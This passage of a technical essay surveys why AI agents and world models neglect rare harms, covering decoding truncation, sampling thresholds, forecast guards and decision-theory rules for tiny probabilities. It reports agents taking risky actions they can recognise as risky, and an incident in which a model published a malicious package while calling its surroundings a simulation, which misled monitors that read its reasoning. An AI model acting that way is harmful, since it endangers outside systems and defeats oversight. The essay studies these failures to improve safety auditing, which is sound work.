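
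These events were also fairly common, making up a median of about 16% of steps. Liu and Tang counted only the sign of each reward, so they didn't test whether a model correctly predicts the size of a rare penalty.

### When a rare physical rule applies

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, studied rarer cases with the TailWorld benchmark. A model receives a video of two objects colliding, which reveals how bouncy they are and how their masses compare. It then receives half a second of a new scene with the same objects and predicts the next five seconds. The researchers computed the outcome under the rule in the video and under a rule common in training, so they could tell which one a wrong prediction resembled. Rare rules made up 5% of the training samples, and common rules appeared 1, 4 or 16 times as often.

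In the paper's examples, MaNGO, a strong earlier method, predicted motion closer to the common rule even though the video showed the rare one. The paper's method, RIFT, fits a rule to the motion in the video and has a separate setting for how strongly to favor frequent rules. Its average position error in two-dimensional scenes was 9 centimeters, compared with 18 for the next best method.

Reducing the preference for frequent rules makes sense when the video clearly identifies the rule. When the video is ambiguous, frequency is evidence about which rule applies, and ignoring it makes rare rules seem too likely. RIFT also couldn't predict a collision if the earlier footage showed no sign of it.

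### Searching for badly predicted transitions

If the data lack important transitions, the most direct fix is to collect more data, and a search can help decide what to collect. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to play Minecraft in ways that their world model predicted badly. They then trained the world model on both these failures and ordinary human play. Each failure adds information that imagined rollouts can't, because the real game supplies the correct outcome.

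For comparison, the researchers gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training, but on new data from a fixed policy that imitates people. PROWL's prediction error was 2.5% lower than this copy's on tasks left out of the original training, and 5.8% lower on failures that other runs of the search had found. These gains are modest, and the two figures come from different settings of the method, each run only once.

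The search needs limits. Güzel and colleagues penalized the policy for straying from humanlike play. When the penalty was too weak, the policy mostly swung the camera around rapidly, which produced large errors but taught the model little of use. A delivery robot would also need a safe place to fail, such as a test track. PROWL can find unusual actions quickly, but a collision that follows an ordinary action once in 1,000 times still takes about 1,000 attempts to observe.

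### Steering a video model toward a rare event

Sometimes a model can produce a rare event but seldom does. Waiting for the event to come up by chance is slow with video world models, such as the one Waymo uses to simulate rare driving situations, because a single video can take several minutes to generate. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such events without that wait.

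A diffusion model turns random noise into a video, and in the models StressDream uses, the same noise and actions always give the same video. StressDream generates a video and uses a vision-language model (one that can answer questions about images) to check whether, say, a collision occurs. It then adjusts the noise to make a "yes" answer more likely and repeats this 10 or 20 times. A second objective keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because otherwise the videos become implausible.

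On robot-arm tasks, steering raised the share of real failures that the model also generated from 54% to 94%. On five rare driving events, 20 rounds of steering produced a closer match to the requested event than the best of 40 random samples. Seo and colleagues also used the method to retrain a robot policy, giving less weight to demonstrations that steering could turn into failures. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

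Steering can't make a model generate an event it never learned. When researchers steered a driving model trained without collision footage toward a crash, the model made the other car vanish. A version trained on collision footage produced the crash.

Steering also doesn't show how often an event happens. The share of steered videos that contain a crash depends mainly on how well the steering works. The engineer could estimate the model's own probability of a crash from random samples, but that can be far from the real probability, especially if the model was trained on footage chosen because it contains crashes. StressDream might produce a convincing video of a collision in the shortcut whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, but the robot should take the shortcut only at the lower rate. To tell the two rates apart, the engineer needs records of how many real trips took place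 and how many ended in a collision.

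## Checking what language-model agents leave out when they foresee consequences

When a language model serves as an agent's world model, the agent (or a second model that assists it) writes a forecast of an action's consequences, which the agent reads before deciding. Decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text, can leave a collision out of the forecast even if the model gives it the right probability.

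### How decoding drops unlikely words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoding method picks one. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01. The common methods change these as follows:

| Method | Rule | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
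| Greedy | Always take the likeliest token | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Temperature T = 0.5 | Raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale | 0.960, 0.038, 0.0014, 0.00015 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | Keep the k likeliest tokens | 0.808, 0.162, 0.030, 0 |
| Top-p (nucleus), p = 0.95 | Keep the fewest tokens that total at least p | 0.833, 0.167, 0, 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | Keep tokens at least 0.1 times as likely as the top one | 0.833, 0.167, 0, 0 |

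A low temperature makes rare outcomes rarer. If one outcome has a probability of 0.01 and the only other has 0.99, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the first to about 0.0001, so it takes about a hundred times as many samples to see it. Top-k, top-p and min-p sampling remove some low-probability tokens entirely, and drawing more samples can't recover them.

Top-p removes 4% of the probability at one step in this example, and the losses add up over a text. If 20 steps in a row each lose 4%, the truncated decoder cannot produce about 56% (1 − 0.96^20) of the texts that the model would write without truncation, because each of them contains at least one removed token.

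*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model is confident. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example from GPT-2. After "My name", the model gave "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 would rule out "was", which is also good English. If one token decides between a safe arrival at 0.999 and a collision at 0.001, any top-p setting up to 0.999 removes the collision.

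Engineers truncate because models also give a little probability to thousands of tokens that make no sense. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the decoder picks is a possible one. But a dropped token may also be possible.

Beam search looks for the most likely whole text. At each step it extends several partial texts with every possible token and keeps only the most likely results. In the 20-step example, a beam of 21 texts would contain the single most likely text and the 20 texts that replace one of its tokens with the second choice. Together they cover less than 6% of the probability, and none contains a third or fourth choice. All 21 might describe the same future in different words, even if an agent treats them as different futures.

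All these methods act on words rather than events, so a different phrasing can restore an outcome that would otherwise be left out. The word "hits" may fall below the cutoff after "the robot", but it may be the most likely next word after "the main danger is that the robot". A token's probability is also a poor estimate of an event's probability, because it depends partly on how people write about such events.

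### From a forecast to a decision

Even if the robot's language model has the right probabilities and the engineer turns off truncation, a single forecast of the shortcut omits the collision 99.9% of the time, and a set of five omits it 99.5% of the time. If the program keeps only the most common outcome among the five, it discards the collision even when one forecast includes it. If the agent then scores each action by the consequences on its list, it treats any harm missing from the list as impossible.

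Better forecasts don't help an agent that rarely uses them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that handle both images and text try out moves in a simulator before making them. In tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, but most models still did slightly worse on average with access to it. Across all the tasks, some models used simulation less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. One common mistake was to simulate a single future and treat it as certain.

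### Finding out whether decoding is to blame

A harm can also be missing because training has narrowed the model's output so far that the harm had almost no probability before decoding began. Or the forecast may include the harm and the agent may fail to act on it. An auditor can separate these causes with a few tests:

1. Rerun the forecast many times at a temperature of 1 with all truncation off. If the harm now appears at a reasonable rate, decoding was suppressing it.
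2. If it doesn't, ask the model for a list of possible outcomes with probabilities. A harm that appears in the list but almost never in the samples points to a narrowed distribution.
3. Put the harm and its probability in the agent's prompt. If the agent still takes a bad risk, the fault lies in how it uses the information.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show that the narrowing can be severe. They asked GPT-4o 200 times, at a temperature of 1, to choose A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. It answered A every time. For some target distributions, the most likely answer was over a million times as likely as the second most likely. Restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2.

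The same model could list the probabilities almost perfectly, which was easy because the prompt had already stated them. On a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), its average error was 0.03 when listing the probabilities and 0.52 when sampling. On 100 opinion-survey questions, where the model had to work out the distribution of answers itself, its error was 0.22 when listing and 0.46 when simulating people one by one.

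Much of the narrowing comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In three model families, Jang and colleagues measured an average sampling error of about 0.2 before this training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. In a fourth, OLMo 2, where they could test every stage, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

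Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the effect of preference training to the people who rate the answers. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the one that an untuned model considered more typical. Let α be the strength of this preference and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untuned model. Among equally good answers, training then raises each original probability to the power

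$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

and rescales. If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5.

This is a preference for typical text, so it doesn't prove that models leave accidents out of their forecasts. Further training also doesn't always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on example texts can end up less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

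### Agents that recognize a risk and take it anyway

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to expose agent failures that are rare in ordinary use. A language model imitates the agent's tools, such as a file system or a bank account, so a tester can try many risky situations without endangering anything real. The 144 test cases cover 36 sets of tools and nine kinds of risk. Like any simulator, though, the language model can leave out things that the real tools would do.

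In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used ToolEmu to collect 328 runs in which an agent did something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They then tested nine models on the same situations.

| Task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Recognize the risk in a short description | over 98% |
| Recognize the risk in the full record of the run | 60–88% |
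| Continue safely from just before the risky action | 5–26% |

The gap is large, but the test exaggerates it somewhat. The right answer to the first two tasks was always "yes, this is risky", which favors a model that tends to say yes. The test also used situations in which an agent had already failed, so the last row doesn't show how often agents fail in general. Greedy decoding could explain part of the gap too. The researchers ran every model at a temperature of 0, so a warning that a model would have written in 30% of samples might never have appeared.

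The later *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) automates the search for risky situations by generating its own scenarios. It found that 12 agents behaved unsafely at an average rate of 47.1%, with several models above 70%. These figures also come from situations chosen to be risky.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether forecasts improve an agent's behavior. They ran four models without forecasts, with forecasts the models could request, or with a guard that forecast the result of each action and blocked risky ones. The table gives the models' safety scores out of 100 on digital office tasks.

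| Model | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Optional forecasts made two of the models less safe. The guard helped all four models here but used about six times as many tokens. On household tasks, it raised the share of tasks completed safely for only one model.

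The guard's safety benefit also depended little on accurate forecasts. When the researchers replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text for Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 but task completion dropped from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing has few chances to do harm, so an auditor should look at the two scores together.

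Several models also caught far fewer risks when forecasting more than one step ahead. In some cases their overall accuracy held steady, because missing a rare risk barely affects an average. A forecast that misses a risk can also do harm by reassuring the agent. In one run that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent proceeded without further checks after a forecast of zero risk.

An agent can also explain away evidence of danger. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a security exercise in which the prompt told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.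 When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to treat the outputs as real. Anthropic attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness and found no single root cause. Its analysis doesn't show that decoding was responsible.

### Weighing small probabilities

In the simplest tests, the model only chooses between two options. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose 100 times between a certain 0 and a gamble that gained 1 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise lost 10, for an average loss of 0.1. The models weren't given the odds but received the results of both options after every round.

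The models took the gamble in 74–90% of rounds, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented past results. People took it in 71%. The models mostly chose whichever option had done better in the previous round, and a player who always did that would take this gamble about 90% of the time. Changing the temperature made very little difference, which suggests decoding wasn't the main cause.

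Newer models can do much better. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models three pairs of gambles in many versions. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected value, while the correlations for leading conversational models were below 0.5. When the prompt listed 20 or 100 past results instead of the probabilities, the conversational models moved much further from expected value, but the leading reasoning models usually moved only a little.

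Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each model distorts probabilities, using a parameter that equals 1 for no distortion and is lower when the model gives small probabilities too much weight. For the leading reasoning models, it was 0.81–0.84 with stated probabilities and about 1 with past results. These estimates are less reliable than the choices themselves, because *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that this kind of formula fits some models poorly. The results show little sign that reasoning models neglect small probabilities they are given. But a list of 100 past trips would usually contain no 1-in-1,000 collision, and good reasoning about the list wouldn't reveal that risk.

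### Asking for a list of outcomes

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which means asking a model for several answers and a probability for each. In one version, the prompt requests only answers with probabilities below 0.10. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. This is encouraging, but variety in poems and jokes is weak evidence that a forecast will include rare accidents.

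Asking for probabilities may not improve the list much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or somewhat worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. Small models may not be able to follow the format. When *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried the published prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 46 of 100 lists gave every outcome a probability of zero, and 14 more contained only impossible outcomes.

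To make a decision, the agent should average over the whole list. If it instead draws one outcome, as in text generation, it will draw the collision only once in 1,000 tries. A list of five outcomes also works like top-k with k = 5, because any sixth outcome is left out. The prompt can ask for an "anything else" entry with its own probability, and the program can assign that entry the worst possible return, as a cautious planner does with pruned outcomes. If the entry's probability is large enough, however, the robot will again refuse every route.

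### Searching separately for harm

Another approach is to ask specifically what could go wrong. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, had models list possible harms, analyze their consequences and set limits on the response before writing it. In simulated workplaces where the agent had a motive to misbehave, the prompt alone reduced harmful actions as follows:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Listing harms first |
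|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 10% | 2% |

General reasoning helped only one of the three models, so the benefit seems to come from looking for harm. After further training with this method, all three models took no harmful actions in any set of 100 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ordinary safety training had already lowered the rate to 1–2%, so the method accounts for only part of the reduction. The trials also tested deliberate misconduct, and listing harms may work less well for accidents.

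Tang and colleagues used one step to reduce the situation to a short description. A separate verifier, which was the same language model in a different role, then checked each proposed action and sent risky ones back for revision. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the "continue safely" task rose from 14% to 69%. With a safety reminder in the agent's own prompt instead, it was 45%.

A verifier should judge the action and the evidence without relying on the agent's explanation. Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The verifier also needs a broad enough definition of harm. *SafePred* (2026), which predicts the risks of an agent's actions on a computer, made agents safer in its own tests, but an analysis of its failures concludes that such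 a guard is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its safety policy.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) builds on ToolEmu and has agents quit when they can't rule out negative consequences. Taken literally, that rule would prevent the delivery robot from ever leaving its depot, because an accident is possible on every route.

### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often don't act on the probabilities they state. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, models scored substantially lower than they would have by following the best policy for their stated confidence. An engineer can avoid this by having the model supply the outcomes and probabilities and using ordinary code to calculate the expected value. Asking the model to show its math is less dependable. In experiments by Ge and colleagues,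 asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well.

An auditor can check whether a model's decisions match its probability estimates with prompts like those in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which ask for the probability of an event and whether to buy insurance against it. A model that puts the chance of a 10,000 loss at 0.001 should pay up to 10 for full cover. If it refuses to pay 5, it is giving the loss less weight than its own estimate implies.

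The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, and the output format can force the model to round them too coarsely. If the prompt asks for whole percentages, the collision's 0.1% becomes either 0% or 1%, so the shortcut's calculated value is either 1 or about −99.

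## Identifying the decision rule the agent in effect follows

If a prompt asks for whole percentages, the agent rounds every risk below half a percent to zero and ignores it. The faults in sampling, search, learning and decoding also amount to unwritten rules about rare outcomes. Once an engineer states the rule, people can decide whether to accept it, and the engineer can work out whether a larger budget would change it.

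### Rules that people have defended

The standard rule is to maximize expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is. In the early eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested an exception, treating very small probabilities as zero. Smith (2014) argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that rationality permits this, and Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we ought to do it.

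The proposed cutoffs differ enormously. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) reports that Buffon based his cutoff of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, based on a coin landing tails 50 times in a row.

A rule of this kind also has to specify what the cutoff applies to. Kosonen's simplest version, Naive Discounting, drops every outcome o whose probability p(o) is below a threshold t and scales up the rest:

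$$V_{\text{naive}} = \frac{\sum_{p(o)\ge t} p(o)\,u(o)}{\sum_{p(o)\ge t} p(o)}$$

State Discounting drops improbable states instead, where a state is a way the world could be that settles the result of every option. Tail Discounting, which Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and cuts a probability of t from each end. If q(τ) is the return at quantile τ, then

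$$V_{\text{tail}} = \frac{1}{1-2t}\int_t^{1-t} q(\tau)\,d\tau$$

With t = 0.0025, all three rules give the shortcut a value of 1. They give different values for the version with 1,000 kinds of catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.00001. Suppose every catastrophe causes a loss of about 10,000, but no two losses are exactly equal. Naive Discounting and State Discounting drop all the catastrophes and give the shortcut a value of 1. Tail Discounting drops only the worst quarter and gives it a value of about −74. The true value is about −99.

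### Finite sampling gives a random threshold

A robot that samples 100 rollouts takes the shortcut only if none of them contains a collision. The table compares this robot with one that ignores any outcome rarer than 0.7% and one that maximizes expected value.

| Collision probability | Takes the shortcut with 100 rollouts | With a fixed 0.7% threshold | Maximizing expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
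| 0.0001 | 99% | Always | About break-even |
| 0.001 | 90.5% | Always | Never |
| 0.01 | 37% | Never | Never |
| 0.03 | 5% | Never | Never |

The sampling robot has no single cutoff. To see what it has instead, suppose the simulator decides whether each rollout ends in a collision by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it is below p. The batch contains no collision exactly when the smallest of the n numbers, T, is at least p. The robot therefore ignores the collision whenever p is no greater than T, and

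$$P(T \ge p) = (1-p)^n$$

The robot in effect applies a threshold that it draws at random for each decision. With 100 rollouts, the median threshold is 0.69%. The threshold is below 0.05% in one decision out of 20 and above 3% in another one out of 20.

Sampling also differs from the philosophers' rules in how it treats an outcome that passes the threshold. Those rules count it at roughly its true probability. The robot counts a single collision in 100 rollouts as a 1% risk, which is ten times too high. (The random threshold describes the robot's choice only if one collision is enough to change it, which here requires a loss above 99.)

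### Why a crowd of samplers doesn't fix the problem

The estimates of 1,000 such robots average to about the right value, but about 905 still take the shortcut. The average return across all 1,000 is about −8.1 per trip, although each could have got 0.

Pooling helps only if the robots do it before they choose. If they average their estimates and then choose together, they will almost certainly take the slow route, but if they vote, about 905 will choose the shortcut and 95 the slow route. The majority would reject the shortcut only if the collision probability were above 0.69%, so voting replaces the random threshold with a nearly fixed one. Running a language-model agent several times and keeping the most common answer has the same problem.

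*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes people whose choices look accurate only in aggregate. In one experiment, participants sorted items into two categories. The share who chose each category almost perfectly matched the probabilities from an ideal statistical model, but the individual answers suggested that each person was using only one or a few possible rules. A group's choices can match the right probabilities even when most of its members choose badly. If 1,000 robots each ran a single rollout, about one would refuse the shortcut. That share matches the collision rate, but the other 999 robots would make the wrong choice.

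### Fixed cutoffs depend on the description

A simulator that drops outcomes with a probability below 1 in 2,000 keeps the shortcut's collision, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If an engineer splits "collision" into three equally likely outcomes (hitting a pedestrian, a cyclist or a parked car), each has a probability of 1 in 3,000. The simulator then drops all three, and the shortcut's value rises from −9.001 to 1. A decoder that truncates can drop a danger in the same way when the model splits its probability across several wordings.

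This change does not affect a robot that averages ordinary rollouts. The chance that 100 rollouts include no collision is still 90.5%, whatever the engineer calls the collisions. Rewording the outcomes affects a sampler only if the program counts distinct outcomes, as progressive widening does.

Splitting can also exaggerate a danger. Suppose the simulator divides safe arrival into 1,000 equally likely arrival times. Each arrival time has a probability of 0.000999, so the collision, at 0.001, is now the most likely outcome. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome would treat the collision as certain.

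Pruss (2022) shows how badly a probability cutoff can fail when there are many outcomes. Suppose a lottery pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some very large number. It is obviously worth playing, but every outcome has a tiny probability, so a rule that ignores tiny probabilities leaves nothing to evaluate. One could instead drop outcomes until their total probability reaches a limit, but Pruss points out that this doesn't determine which ones to drop. Top-p decoding limits the total probability in this way, and it drops the least likely tokens first, regardless of how much harm they describe.

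Kosonen discusses treating outcomes as different only if someone would prefer one to another, which would make the three collisions a single outcome if they were equally bad. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighboring outcomes until each group is probable enough to count. For a language-model agent, this means turning off truncation, grouping the finished forecasts by how much harm they describe, and only then discarding anything. Merging tokens during decoding wouldn't work, because one token seldom shows how a forecast will end.

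Ignoring an outcome below the cutoff can distort other decisions as well. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent that excludes a state will refuse any bet on it. For the same reason, the robot wouldn't pay even 0.01 per trip for a bumper that prevents all collisions, although the bumper would be worth 10.

### Tails, caps and failure limits

A quantile critic comes closest to Tail Discounting, because with N quantiles, how extreme the returns are in the worst or best 1/(2N) doesn't affect the value. The critic therefore ignores rare windfalls as well as rare disasters. Unlike Tail Discounting, it still counts the tails, but as if they had the return at the nearest quantile, which is similar to a variant that Kosonen calls Stochastic Discounting. Both forms of discounting combine all the bad outcomes before applying the cutoff, so dividing a collision into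 several kinds wouldn't cause it to be ignored.

Clipping rewards is a different sort of rule because it limits utility and leaves probabilities unchanged. The clipped value, 1 − 2p, still falls steadily as collisions become more likely. Limiting utility isn't irrational in itself, since Kosonen shows that the usual axioms of expected utility theory require a limit. But a limit of −1 makes a collision only as bad as a single delivery is good, which few people would accept.

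Requiring that a policy have no failures in n scenarios resembles a chance constraint, which accepts any policy whose probability of failure is below a chosen limit. Once the engineer has defined what counts as a failure, both rules treat all failures alike, however severe. Unlike a chance constraint, the test is random, so a policy slightly above the limit can pass and one slightly below it can fail. The scenario approach quantifies that uncertainty.

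| Mechanism | Rule in effect | Does more computation change the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging n fresh rollouts | Ignore outcomes rarer than a random threshold, typically about 0.7/n, and overweight rare ones that appear | Yes, more rollouts lower the threshold |
| Truncated decoding or a pruned simulator | Ignore described outcomes below a cutoff | No |
| Planning for the most likely outcome | Ignore every described outcome but one | No |
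| World model that counts real transitions | Ignore outcomes missing from the data | No, only more real data does |
| Critic with N quantiles | Ignore the extreme 1/(2N) at each end of the returns | More training doesn't, more quantiles do |
| Clipped rewards | Maximize expected value with each reward capped | No |
| Clipped errors | Go roughly by the median return | No |
| Normalized advantages, four attempts at each route | Avoid the shortcut only if about a quarter of trips or more end in collisions | More groups don't, larger groups do |
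| Requiring no failures in n scenarios | Accept any policy that fails rarely enough, whatever a failure costs | Yes, more scenarios lower the limit |

An auditor who can't read the code can often identify the rule by experiment. If the value the agent assigns to an action falls smoothly as collisions become more likely but stays the same when the collision penalty increases, the program is probably clipping rewards. A sudden drop at one probability suggests a cutoff, and if splitting the collision into several kinds moves the drop, the cutoff applies to each separately described outcome. If the agent's choice changes when the same test is repeated, sampling is the likely cause. Results are harder to interpret when an agent has several faults, so it helps to switch off one suspected mechanism at a time.

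### People who learn from samples

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that people also neglect rare outcomes when they learn about them by sampling. Half of the study's 100 students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half drew outcomes by pressing buttons as many times as they liked, then made one choice that counted for money.

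One problem resembled the shortcut. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who drew samples. All 12 students who drew the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, but only 6 of the 13 who drew it at least that often did. Across the six problems, the median number of draws was 15.

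*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analyzed more than 70,000 choices from studies of this kind. People made a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. In those trials, they chose the option with the better sample average 89% of the time, much as the robot does. On average, choices made after reading and after sampling differed by 9.7 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points when one option was certain and nearly disappeared when both were risky.

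Small samples don't explain the whole difference, which remained when Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which the observed frequencies were within 10% of the true probabilities. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error can explain. One possible reason is that people give more weight to their latest draws, but of 21 studies, ten found this effect, nine found none and two found the opposite.

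The comparison with the robot is therefore limited. A program that averages its rollouts equally gives recent ones no extra weight, and a representative sample would correct its neglect of rare outcomes. These experiments also count anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare, so they provide little direct evidence about how people treat a risk of 1 in 1,000.

### When a few samples are enough

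Vul and colleagues argue that one or a few samples can be the best number because sampling takes time. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and a correct choice earns $1. Guessing between two options earns $50 on average. If drawing one sample before each choice takes another second, the person can make only 50 choices, so even perfect accuracy couldn't earn more than $50. When samples take less time, sampling becomes worthwhile, but one sample remains the best number over a wide range of sampling times.

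That result depends on the payoffs in their two-option problems, where a correct choice gains 1 and a wrong one loses either 0 or 1. The shortcut breaks this assumption because it turns out better on 999 trips in 1,000 but is still the wrong route to take. Increasing the number of rollouts from 100 to 2,995 cuts the expected loss from about 8.1 to 0.45 per trip. The extra rollouts are worth running if each reduces the payoff by less than about 0.0027, where a successful delivery earns 1. If the robot can reuse the result for 1,000 trips, that limit rises to about 2.7 per rollout.

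Vul and colleagues predicted that people would use more samples when more was at stake. Across 25 earlier studies, the estimated number of samples correlated with the stakes at 0.61. The robot can't adjust its number of samples this way if it learns the stakes only from its own rollouts. A batch of rollouts without a collision makes the decision look easy and unimportant, so someone has to tell the robot in advance that a collision is possible and would be very harmful.

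An agent with that information can spend a small budget much better. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, suggest that people's tendency to think of extreme events too readily may be a sensible use of limited time. Their model, utility-weighted sampling, favors outcomes that are far from some reference value u₀. It draws outcome o with probability

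$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o)-u_0|$$

Measured against the slow route's 0, the shortcut's safe arrival has a weight of 0.999 × 1 and its collision has a weight of 0.001 × 10,000, so the robot draws a collision about 91% of the time. It corrects for this by dividing each return by the factor by which the method changed that outcome's probability. Every safe draw then counts as about +11 and every collision as about −11, and the average over many draws is still −9.001. A single draw gives the right choice 91% of the time, compared with less than 10% for 100 ordinary rollouts.

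However, the robot must already know roughly how likely and how harmful a collision is. If it knew both exactly, it could calculate the shortcut's value without sampling. The method is more useful when there are many possible accidents and the agent has only rough estimates of each. It can't account for an accident that is missing from both the agent's memory and its simulator.

### Defect or economy

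A serious argument for ignoring tiny probabilities is that an agent that never ignores them can give up almost everything for a negligible chance of an enormous reward. Kosonen's example is a stranger who promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in return for a little money. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* adds that the probabilities people assign often mix the odds within a model with doubts about whether the model is right. When a probability like one in a trillion comes mostly from those doubts, treating it as zero may be wiser than multiplying it by a huge payoff.

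This argument gives the shortcut little support. An engineer can measure a collision rate of 1 in 1,000, which is well above the cutoffs proposed by Buffon, Condorcet and Monton. A sampling robot would need about 6,900 rollouts per decision to bring its median threshold down to Buffon's cutoff, and about 1.4 quadrillion to match Monton's. Kosonen also observes that a personal choice of threshold is easier to defend for someone's own preferences than in ethics, and here the people in the robot's way bear much of the risk.

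Replacing the accidental rule with a deliberate threshold would create its own problems. Kosonen gives an example with a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1. Suppose the agent compares two options at a time and ignores any state whose probability is below the threshold. Numbers that lead to the same pair of payoffs count as one state.

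- A beats B, because the 2% chance of $1,000 just counts.
- B beats C, because the 1% chance of $1,000 doesn't.
- C beats A, because the numbers 1 and 2 now lead to different pairs of payoffs, so each is a separate state with a probability of 1%. The agent ignores both and prefers $1 to nothing.

Tail Discounting avoids this particular circle, but Kosonen shows that an agent using it can accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the idea leads either to circular preferences or back to the extreme gambles it was meant to avoid.

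Using few samples and neglecting rare outcomes is reasonable when the worst outcome is mild or the agent can recover from it, but not when one rare loss can outweigh all the gains. An engineer can usually tell which case applies before running any rollouts, because it depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome could be.

### Independent errors and shared ones

Robots that plan afresh make independent errors, while copies of one trained policy all make the same error. The expected number of collisions is the same in both cases, but the actual number varies more when the robots share a policy. If 1,000 robots each make 100 trips, they will have about 90 collisions if they plan afresh. If they use copies of a policy trained on 100 rollouts, there is a 90.5% chance of about 100 collisions and a 9.5% chance of none.

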